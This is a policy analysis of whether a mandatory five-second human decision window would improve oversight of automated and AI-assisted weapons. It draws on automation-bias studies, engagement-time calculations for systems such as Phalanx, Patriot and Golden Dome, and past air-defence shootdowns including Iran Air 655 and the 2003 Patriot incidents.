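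When the map showed old positions, players still shot more than 90 percent of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends than when it was up to date. They did no better in the round where Bryant and Smith had warned them about the lag. They also became more inclined to fire at whatever appeared. Players probably assumed a figure was an enemy when they saw no blue dot where it stood.

The harm came from out-of-date information, and nobody had to wait before firing. Bryant and Smith did not analyse players' response times because they could not separate the time it took to notice a figure from the time it took to identify it. They also call their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary". Congress cannot use their experiment to determine how long a person needs to identify a target, or to show that a ten-second wait before firing would be too long.

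A decision window creates a practical problem if the screen freezes so that the officer can study the recommendation. If she approves the attack after five seconds, the picture is at least five seconds old, and a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour has moved about 83 metres. Someone else may also have driven into the area. A rule that makes operators wait should require the display to keep updating and to show any change since the recommendation. A warning that the data may be old would probably not be enough, since such a warning did not help the players.

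### Automation bias when time is short

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also bases its argument on the claim that time pressure strengthens automation bias. To support this claim, it cites a 2004 conference paper by the engineer M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision aids and a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues in a medical informatics journal.

The claim is plausible because accepting a recommendation takes almost no time and checking it takes longer, so a short deadline makes it harder to finish a check. When the system is usually right, most checks also find no error. If 99 out of 100 recommendations are correct, an operator who approves everything will look fast and competent until the system makes a mistake.

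Some experimental evidence supports this. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an earlier study in which giving people more time made them less likely to anchor on an AI recommendation and brought their predictions closer to their own knowledge. But the paper also notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet explicitly studied the trade-off between accuracy and time in AI-assisted decisions. This research offers no basis for estimating how much a five-second wait would reduce automation bias.

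A legal minimum would also relieve only one source of pressure. The officer could no longer approve an attack in one second, but she would still know that the vessel might be about to fire. Her commander might expect a quick answer, and other recommendations might be waiting. She could spend the five seconds waiting to press the button instead of checking the recommendation.

### Experiments that made people wait

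A few researchers have tested whether people make better use of AI advice when they have to wait. The closest match to ARI's proposal is an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). When a participant's trust in the AI was above eight out of ten, the program showed the recommendation and then made the participant wait ten seconds before making a final decision. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance (following bad advice or rejecting good advice) and made final decisions more accurate.

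*Adjust for Trust* also tested a wait before the recommendation. When participants' trust was below five out of ten, they saw a message saying that the AI was thinking, and the recommendation appeared ten seconds later. This wait did not help, but people who distrusted the AI may have had a different problem, since they were more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. The comparison therefore cannot show that waiting after a recommendation is better than waiting before one.

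This is encouraging for ARI, whose window would also open after the recommendation and is meant for people who trust the machine too much. But the pause was twice as long as ARI's, and the program imposed it only when trust was high. If a wait applies to every decision, people could come to sit through it without thinking. The participants also weren't deciding whether to fire a weapon, and they weren't facing an imminent attack.

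*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In one, participants saw a message that the AI was processing an image and waited 30 seconds for its suggestion and explanation. The researchers expected people to form their own view during the wait and then compare it with the AI's. In another, participants had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion.

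*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* reports that people relied less on an AI's wrong suggestions when they gave their own answer before seeing its advice. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems benefited most. Experts, though, might pay less attention to good advice after putting effort into their own answer. In another experiment that the 2023 paper describes, people who answered first spent no more time on the task than people who saw the AI's advice from the start.

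This suggests that a warship's console could use the same few seconds to show the officer the vessel, its track and the camera image, and ask her to mark the vessel as hostile, civilian or unclear before revealing the software's recommendation. If her judgment and the recommendation differed, she would have a specific reason to look again. ARI's minimum would not encourage this design, because it counts time only from when the recommendation appears. A statute could instead count the time the operator sees the evidence without the recommendation, provided that the weapon cannot fire before she has seen both.

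### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried reviews concerns a case where the reviewers may have had plenty of time. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants and potential targets. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

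If their account is right, these reviews lasted four times as long as ARI's minimum and would have complied with it. No incoming missile set a deadline. The targets were people whom the military could watch for hours, and an analyst could have spent much longer on each name had the military wanted it. The reviews were short because the system produced so many names and because superiors accepted such a narrow check. Twenty seconds is enough to confirm that a voice or face belongs to a man, but that does not establish whether the software picked the right man.

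A minimum review time does little to slow this kind of work. At 20 seconds each, one person can approve 180 targets in an hour, and a five-second minimum would allow 720. If Congress worries about mass approval, it would achieve more by specifying what the reviewer has to check, as the House bill does by calling for a second source that does not come only from AI.

### What an operator could do in five seconds

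Suppose the officer on the destroyer is looking at another screen when the recommendation appears. If the driving times are a rough guide, she needs half a second to look up and perhaps three seconds in all to glance over her displays. That leaves about two seconds to compare what she sees with the recommendation. She might notice fishing nets on the camera image, or a friendly ship's symbol in the same place as the supposed attack craft. She might also remember that another officer identified this vessel an hour ago, but she would have no time to consult anyone else.

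Whether this is good enough depends on what happens when the five seconds end. If the weapon needs her explicit approval, five seconds is only a minimum. If she feels uneasy after four seconds, she can keep looking for another 30, or refuse. The minimum then prevents the quickest reflex approvals and need not be long enough for a full check. The experiments support a modest rule of this kind, but they do not show that five seconds is better than four or eight.

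If the weapon fires by itself unless the operator stops it, five seconds is also the most time she has to look up, understand the situation, find the error and press the button. A distracted driver needs about seven seconds to regain awareness and at least eight to detect a hidden hazard, so five seconds would often be too short. The driving evidence suggests a minimum of at least eight to 12 seconds for a supervised weapon that is not defending against an urgent attack. Even that would be too short for any error she can find only by asking someone else.

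## How much time do defensive weapons leave for a human decision?

Defensive weapons leave a person between no time and several minutes to decide, depending more on the target than on the weapon. A tank has a fraction of a second to stop a rocket-propelled grenade fired from close by. A ship's gun may have to fire immediately at a supersonic missile, but its crew could have more than three minutes to assess a speedboat.

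### The time budget

The time left for a person is whatever remains after the sensors, computers and interceptor have taken what they need:

human time = (detection range − range by which the threat must be hit) ÷ closing speed − processing time − interceptor flight time

Detection range is the distance at which a sensor first picks up the threat. Closing speed is how fast the distance to the threat shrinks. Processing time covers tracking the threat, predicting its path and recommending a shot. The interceptor's flight time is how long the defending missile or shell takes to reach the threat.

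Suppose a radar detects a missile 20 kilometres from a ship, and the crew must hit it before it comes within two kilometres. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers those 18 kilometres in 60 seconds. If processing takes ten seconds and the interceptor flies for five, the crew has 45 seconds to decide. At 900 metres per second, the missile covers the same distance in 20 seconds, and the crew has five seconds to decide. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time by almost nine-tenths because processing and interceptor flight still take 15 seconds.

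The formula also implies that each extra second for the crew to decide requires the radar to detect the missile farther away, by the distance the missile flies in one second. Five more seconds therefore require an additional 1.5 kilometres of detection range against the slower missile and 4.5 kilometres against the faster one. A radar on an aircraft might provide this range, but a ship on its own often cannot, because a missile flying just above the waves stays below the horizon until it is fairly close.

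A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in under 0.4 seconds. Drivers in the simulator study by Gold and colleagues needed about half a second just to look up, so nobody could take part in the decision to intercept the grenade, even if the computer needed no time.

### When waiting costs nothing

A five-second window does not always delay firing by five seconds. In the slower missile case, the computer recommends a shot when the missile is 17 kilometres away. If the window opens then, it closes when the missile is 15.5 kilometres away, and the crew still has another 40 seconds before it must launch. If the interceptor cannot reach beyond five kilometres, the crew would have to wait well past the end of the window anyway.

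A crew that fires early can watch the result and fire again if the first shot misses, but using all 45 seconds leaves time for only one attempt. The formula gives the longest a person can take and still hit the threat once, so a sensible officer would keep some of that time in reserve. Against the faster missile, a five-second window would use all the available time and leave no reserve.

In a passage in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Paul Scharre argues that a person could stay in the loop for many weapons without much delay, because the operator would only have to authorise targets and the weapon would steer itself.

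### Active protection on vehicles

Active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist have only milliseconds to react to threats like grenades. Feickert (2016), in *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, writes that these systems acquire, track and respond to threats automatically. On a tank with Trophy, four radars cover all sides and the system launches its countermeasure without waiting for the crew, according to Overt Defense's *First Trophy Active Protection System Delivered to US Army* (2019).

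Trophy seems to work reasonably well on these terms. *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Package version 3 (SEPv3) Tank*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), gives preliminary results from 2021 in which Trophy intercepted most incoming threats. Those tests took place in basic range conditions, which are easier than a battlefield.

The crew makes its decisions before and after the shot. Experienced soldiers who helped test Iron Fist on the Bradley, an infantry fighting vehicle, suggested to DOT&E letting the commander put chosen protection zones on standby while troops get in and out. A countermeasure that goes off beside the vehicle could injure those troops. Before any grenade is in the air, the commander has much more than five seconds to weigh that danger.

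After an interception, Trophy reports the type of threat and where it came from to the crew, according to Leonardo DRS's *Trophy Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2022). If the crew then wants to fire back, that would be a separate engagement against people. The crew would have more than milliseconds to decide, although the attackers could shoot again soon.

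Anti-tank missiles can come from much farther away than grenades. One fired from three kilometres at 300 metres per second would fly for ten seconds, but the crew has all of that time only if a sensor detects the launch. If a radar first detects the missile 300 metres away, the crew has one second before impact.

### Guns against shells, missiles and boats

C-RAM guns have slightly more time, depending on how long the shell or rocket is in the air. Suppose a mortar shell flies for 20 seconds, the radar needs five seconds to find it and predict where it will land, the bullets take one second to reach it, and they must hit it two seconds before it lands. A human then has 12 seconds to decide whether to fire. Under the same assumptions, a rocket launched from nearby that flies for eight seconds leaves no time to decide.

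In the first case, checking whether a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire is more useful than asking whether the shell is hostile, which would hardly be in doubt. The operator can keep track of aircraft before any attack begins.

The American counter-rocket gun is a land version of Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the Navy mounts on ships. Phalanx has two main modes. In automatic mode, its computer identifies a threat, fires and assesses whether the burst destroyed it. In manual mode, the computer identifies the threat and recommends firing, but an operator fires the gun. The operator can sit at a panel near the gun or in the ship's combat information centre.

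The automatic mode exists for missiles that get past a ship's other defences. In a Navy article, *Close-in Weapons Systems*, Kunstmann (2025) describes these weapons as a last line of protection that responds faster than a person could when a threat is seconds from impact. RTX, which makes Phalanx, credits it in *Last line of defense* with stopping a Houthi cruise missile that was within seconds of hitting the destroyer USS Gravely. RTX has an interest in making Phalanx look effective, but the short time is easy to believe.

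Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives the Phalanx gun's range as a couple of miles and the speed of supersonic anti-ship missiles as half a mile to one mile per second. Such a missile would cross two miles in two to four seconds. If the crew had to wait five seconds after the missile came within range, the missile would hit the ship before the gun could fire.

The crew could decide earlier, though, if another radar on the ship detected the missile farther away. A missile detected ten miles out would take between eight and 16 seconds to come within two miles. An officer could approve the engagement during that time, and the gun could fire as soon as the missile was close enough. The gun's operators would need the other radar's data. Kunstmann notes that close-in weapons often connect to larger combat systems such as Aegis.

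Phalanx also has slower targets. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024) lists aircraft, helicopters, small fast boats and surface mines as well as missiles. According to RTX, the newer Block 1B version has control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before engaging it.

The table applies the formula to four of these targets, using illustrative speeds. In each case, the ship is assumed to detect the target five kilometres away and to need to hit it by the time it is one kilometre away. Processing and the bullets' flight are assumed to take five seconds in total.

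| Threat | Speed | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic missile | 800 m/s | 0 seconds |
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | About 8 seconds |
| Helicopter | 70 m/s | About 52 seconds |
| Small fast boat | 20 m/s | 195 seconds |

If the subsonic missile first appeared at three kilometres, less than two seconds would remain. A floating mine barely moves, so the time available depends mostly on the ship's speed, and the captain can slow down or turn away.

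### Aegis and Patriot

Aegis and Patriot fire missiles that reach much farther than guns do, so their crews often start with more time to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that under defined conditions both systems can select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. On an Aegis ship, the computer assigns weapons to targets, and supervisors can intervene or override the assignment.

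Patriot has automatic and manual modes. Its crew can also keep the launchers on standby, and they cannot then fire until someone orders them to ready status. That order may be the last real human decision, because in automatic mode the system can fire as soon as the launchers are ready. In one of the 2003 accidents, an officer gave the order without realising that the system could then fire immediately.

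Americans for Responsible Innovation allows a supervisor of either system a few seconds, which may be right for the hardest targets but not for every target. Suppose Patriot's radar detects a ballistic missile 60 kilometres away, the crew must hit it before it comes within 15 kilometres, and processing and the interceptor's flight take ten seconds each. If the missile travels at 1,500 metres per second, a person has ten seconds to decide. With the same distances and delays, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second would leave 160 seconds.

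Operators can still have very little time to decide if the radar detects an aircraft late. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the total time was ten seconds or less. Even if the computers and the interceptor had needed only three seconds each, the operator would have had at most four.

### Drones and lasers

Many drones fly slowly enough for a person to check them before a weapon fires. A small drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 40 seconds to come within 200 metres of a camera that detects it a kilometre away over open ground. If processing and the interceptor's flight take ten seconds, a person has 30 seconds to decide. But a drone that comes out from behind trees 250 metres away reaches the same line in two and a half seconds, which is too short even for processing and the interceptor's flight.

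The number of incoming weapons can also limit the time for each decision. If 15 drones arrive together, an operator with 30 seconds has two seconds for each one. Approving the whole group at once is quicker, but the operator could easily miss a friendly drone among them.

For laser weapons, the last term in the formula is the time the beam must stay on the drone, instead of the interceptor's flight time. The light reaches the drone almost instantly, but at present power levels the beam takes some seconds to disable it, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). This delay gives a supervisor a last chance to switch the beam off before it does serious damage, whereas a bullet can't be recalled after it is fired.

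### Golden Dome's boost-phase interceptors

Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system, may include interceptors in orbit that would attack intercontinental ballistic missiles while their engines are still burning. This boost phase lasts three to five minutes, which is longer than the time available in the earlier cases, but the interceptors would need some of that time to travel hundreds of kilometres to the missile.

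The American Physical Society worked through the timeline for two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns out sooner. The society uses "decision time" to mean any extra seconds after the system first estimates the missile's path, which people could use to check whether the launch is a real attack, a different kind of missile or a trick. The estimates below leave out the defence of Alaska and the northern United States, which would need earlier interceptions and more interceptors.

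| | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 s after launch | 30 s after launch |
| System can aim an interceptor | 65 s | 45 s |
| Latest useful interception | 285 s | 165 s |
| Interceptors needed against one missile, with no decision time | 400 | 1,600 |
| The same, with 30 s of decision time | 500 | 3,600 |
| Interceptors needed against ten missiles, with no decision time | 4,000 | 16,000 |
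| The same, with 30 s of decision time | 5,500 | 36,000 |

An interceptor that flies at four kilometres per second loses about 120 kilometres of reach if it launches 30 seconds later. The area it can cover shrinks with the square of its reach, so the defender needs more interceptors to fill the gaps. Against the Hwasong-18, an interceptor's reach is already short, and a 30-second delay removes about a third of it.

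On the same geometry, a five-second window would require roughly 5 percent more interceptors against the Hwasong-15 and 12 percent more against the Hwasong-18. A short human decision is physically possible here, unlike with the grenade, and the government could afford it, though at a high price. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office assumed 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles. DefenseScoop (2026) puts the constellation's cost at $720 billion over two decades. If cost rose in proportion to the number of interceptors, the five-second window could add tens of billions of dollars.

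Five seconds might not be enough to learn much, either. According to a 2026 conference talk, *The "Golden Dome"*, it usually takes 30 seconds or more to tell whether a rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attack path. A 2003 study, summarised in Physics Today's *APS study points to severe limits on boost-phase missile defense*, found that the defence would have time for only one shot.

Part of the human check could begin before the machine makes its recommendation. The system needs 15 to 20 seconds between detecting a launch and aiming an interceptor, and an officer could use that time to find out whether anyone had announced a satellite launch or a missile test. This would not delay the shot, although the officer would not yet know where the rocket was heading. A minimum decision time that starts with the machine's recommendation would not count those seconds.

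General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) quote him in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* and argue that nobody will have time to decide on each shot. People would then make their main decision when they choose how much to automate, possibly days before a launch.

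A mistaken shot in a crisis could be very dangerous. According to the American Physical Society, the system would have to intercept many North Korean missiles over China, and interceptors that missed would come down in China or Russia.

The orbital interceptors may never enter service. Guetlein told lawmakers in April that he would not produce them unless they were affordable and the military could build them in large numbers. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) reports that all the competing companies passed the first of four tests this summer. The Space Force wants a demonstration in orbit by 2028.

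Defenders have more time once a missile's engines stop. A North Korean warhead would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes on its way to the continental United States, and interceptors based in Alaska and California would attack it during that period. Their crews should usually have much more than five seconds to decide.

### Which cases leave five seconds?

| Are five seconds available? | Cases |
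|---|---|
| Never | Active protection against a grenade fired from close by; Phalanx against a supersonic missile first detected at five kilometres; a drone that appears at very short range |
| Sometimes | Counter-mortar guns; Phalanx against a subsonic missile; Aegis and Patriot against fast missiles; groups of drones; boost-phase interceptors, if the government buys enough of them |
| Usually | Phalanx against boats and helicopters; Aegis and Patriot against aircraft detected far away; a single drone over open ground; interceptors that attack a warhead coasting through space |

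Phalanx appears in all three rows, so whether a crew has time to decide is much easier to predict from the target's speed and the distance at which sensors detect it than from the name of the weapon.

A crew may misjudge how much time it has because it does not yet know what the target is. If the software labels a distant aircraft as an incoming missile, a crew that trusts the label may believe it has to fire within seconds when it has two minutes to check. The measured speed could reveal the mistake, but only if someone compares it with the label before firing.

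## What happened when air-defence crews had only seconds or minutes?

Air-defence crews have mistakenly shot down airliners and friendly jets after thinking for anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes. A guaranteed five-second decision window might have prevented one of the five shootdowns in the table, the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, but only if the console had warned the officer in charge that a missile was about to launch. The other crews had wrong information that they could hardly have corrected in five seconds, and most of them seem to have had longer than that.

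A legal minimum decision time helps only when a crew would otherwise have fired sooner. Even giving each crew five seconds more than it actually took would probably not have saved many more of these aircraft.

People remember these cases because they went wrong, and there is no matching count of the times crews fired correctly or rightly held their fire. The closest is from John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) counts 11 Patriot engagements of supposed ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of them against friendly aircraft. That share is alarming, but the total is very small and does not include the times an operator stopped the system from making a mistake.

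| Aircraft | What the crew took it for | Time available | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | An attacking fighter | About seven minutes from take-off to launch | 290 |
| British Tornado, 2003 | A missile that homes in on radars | About a minute, or less than ten seconds (accounts differ) | 2 |
| US F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | Unclear | 1 |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | A cruise missile | Ten seconds, according to an Iranian general | 176 |
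| US F/A-18, 2024 | An anti-ship missile | Unclear for the first shot; about a minute more before the second | 0 |

### The British Tornado, March 2003

A Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was heading for them. Hawley notes that the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

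In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry, which found that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers coded radio queries to show that an aircraft is friendly, was not working. The inquiry also found that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and that the battery lacked communications equipment that would have shown its crew what other units could see. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system.

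It is not entirely clear which mode the battery was in. Hawley traces both 2003 accidents to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but according to the British summary, the crew decided to launch.

Sources also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation says less than ten seconds and attributes the figure to Hawley, but his *Patriot Wars* does not contain it. The British investigators thought the crew had about a minute. If they are right, a five-second minimum decision window would not have delayed the shot.

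Waiting longer might still have saved the Tornado. The British investigators concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as new radar data showed its flight path changing, without the operators having to spot the error. They did not say how long this would have taken, so five extra seconds might not have been enough.

This is the best evidence in these cases for some delay, but it is weak evidence for any particular length. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the Tornado case "does not prove" that five seconds would have prevented the accident. The group's own exclusion might also have applied, because the crew thought they were shooting at an incoming missile.

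### The US F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, where they could not fire.

A few days later, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's onboard seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it. Hawley doubts that the crew knew at the time what they had hit.

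Whether five seconds would have helped depends on when the clock started. If it had started when the false missile appeared on the screen, the time might have run out while the director was still giving his order. If it had started when the launchers became ready, and the console had shown a countdown, he could have stopped the launch. He would not have needed to recognise that the missile was false, because he had not meant to fire yet. Five seconds without a countdown would have helped much less, since he did not know there was anything to stop.

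Requiring explicit approval would have been more reliable than either version, because the interceptor would have stayed in its launcher until someone approved the launch.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He thought both crews had acted as their training and commanders had taught them.

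### What Hawley found behind the two accidents

Neither accident surprised Hawley. One of the contractor's engineers had told him that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where its radar has to sort missiles from friendly aircraft and the signals are more ambiguous. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

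The 1991 Gulf War changed that, because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to direct each one. The Army was very confident in the system after the war, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the Army shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced operators. After the 2003 accidents, one of the lead technical investigators told Hawley that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

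The general who asked for Hawley's help described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley explains that operators who have been watching a quiet screen have to work out what is happening before they can respond. In his judgment, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic, whatever the official procedure.

He is also sceptical of undefined legal duties. For roughly 20 years, US air and missile defence had operated under a mandate for "positive human control", and in his experience officials considered it satisfied if someone was sitting at the console. ARI's minimum is more precise, but an operator could just as easily comply with it without exercising real control.

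Too much human control also carried risks. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force, which directs Patriot's fire, barred batteries from shooting without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request it, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, and nobody died because of the restriction. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

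The Army added oversight to the engagement process and began teaching crews to question how the system had classified a target. But Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He asks for longer training on difficult cases and for crews who stay in the job long enough to become good at it. He does not oppose automatic fire, and thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot.

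### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran also used for military aircraft. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. About seven minutes after take-off, they fired two missiles at it and killed everyone on board.

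The captain, Will Rogers, authorised the shot himself, so a person was in the loop. He had known about the aircraft for just under four minutes. He first planned to fire when it came within 20 nautical miles, but chose to wait until it was about ten miles away. That delay alone was probably more than a minute, or over 12 times ARI's minimum.

Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered. The Aegis combat system had correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Operators had reported that it was descending and transmitting a military code. That code probably came from another plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted the crew's reading of the data. Reviewers of his report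 recommended better displays because changes in altitude were hard to see on the large screens.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, uses the Vincennes and Patriot cases to argue that flaws in how the military develops and buys software contribute to accidents like these. He cites the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which the Navy first blamed on the crew before later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. This is a reason to be careful with Fogarty's finding that the machine worked. Aegis had the right altitude, but the crew could misread it when it mattered most.

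Five more seconds would probably not have saved the Airbus. Rogers needed someone to reread the altitude and tell him that the aircraft was climbing. That might have taken five seconds, but his crew had already had several minutes and nobody had corrected the mistake. A second opinion could have helped more, since the captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft harmless.

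### Ukraine International flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for retaliation, but left its airspace open. Shortly after 6 a.m., a Boeing 737 took off from Tehran, and within three minutes a short-range air-defence unit of the Revolutionary Guards had fired at it.

Iran's civil aviation investigators wrote in their 2021 final report that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign its equipment with north, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from another direction. The operator reported a target to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without permission, which the procedures forbade. He launched a second missile about half a minute later.

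Days after the disaster, the commander of the Guards' aerospace force said that the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. A Canadian forensic team later criticised the Iranian investigators for focusing on the missile crew and leaving out senior officials' decision to keep the airspace open.

Even if the general's figure of ten seconds is accurate, the operator had twice ARI's minimum. Another five seconds at the same screen would not have shown him that the launcher was facing the wrong way. He might have contacted the command centre in that time, but the communications fault could easily have lasted longer. Iran's existing rule was stronger than a timed window because it required someone else's approval before launching, but the operator broke it. A lock that physically prevented an unapproved launch would have saved the plane if the command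 centre knew about the flight.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea when it fired on two of the carrier's F/A-18s that were returning to land. The first crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. About a minute after the first launch, the ship fired at the second jet, and that missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

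The cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Several things had gone wrong by then:

- The ship's IFF equipment was failing intermittently, and the people on watch did not know it.
- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening.
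- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches.
- A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.
- Observers on the cruiser thought that all the friendly jets had already landed.

The Navy's investigators treated both launches as the captain's decision, which suggests that Aegis required human approval to fire. They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They concluded that his decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly.

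Inadequate training was a large part of the explanation. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that day's air strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain firmly enough. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis faults, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships.

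Five extra seconds before the first launch would probably not have been enough, because neither the captain nor the people around him knew that his IFF was unreliable or that jets were still in the air. At about the time of the second launch, somebody said on the radio, "Stop shooting at us." A crew that had to wait a little longer might have heard it.

The events that followed make that less likely. According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain waited almost five minutes after the first report without ordering anyone to hold or cease fire. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop. A rule requiring the ship to ask the carrier about any unidentified aircraft near its landing path would have addressed the actual problem.

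ARI's minimum might not have applied to either launch, because the crew believed they were shooting at a missile. The crews that shot down the Tornado, the F/A-18 in 2003 and flight 752 also believed their targets were missiles. Only the Vincennes crew, of those in the table, thought they were firing at a piloted aircraft.

### Friendly fire in 2026

American forces have lost more jets to friendly fire in the war with Iran, but no published findings explain how. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15Es during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived.

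Later reports suggest that the shooter was another fighter. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* says that a Kuwaiti pilot may have fired several missiles while responding to aerial activity that possibly included Iranian drones. Air Data News notes that neither government had confirmed this. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service has since listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses, but a list of losses does not explain what the pilot saw or how long he had to decide.

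The Air Force lost an F-16 near Iran on 4 December. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that another American fighter probably shot it down. Nobody can test a five-second window against these losses until investigators publish a timeline for them.

### Defences that did not fire

Crews can also lose people by not firing. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said its pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one.

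The Americans had known about the jet for about an hour. The missiles took roughly two minutes to reach the ship, but the crew did not detect the launches and learned of the first missile only when a lookout saw it seconds before impact. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired.

Navy investigators blamed the captain and his watch team for failing to prepare the ship's weapons and for misjudging the threat from the jet. The rules of engagement had allowed them to defend themselves, and no mandatory delay prevented them from doing so. Five more seconds of warning would probably not have been enough to ready the gun and clear its line of fire.

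If Phalanx had been in automatic mode, a compulsory five-second wait could have made it fire too late. On the earlier estimates for a subsonic missile, the gun would have had time to wait if it had tracked the missile from five kilometres away, but not from three.

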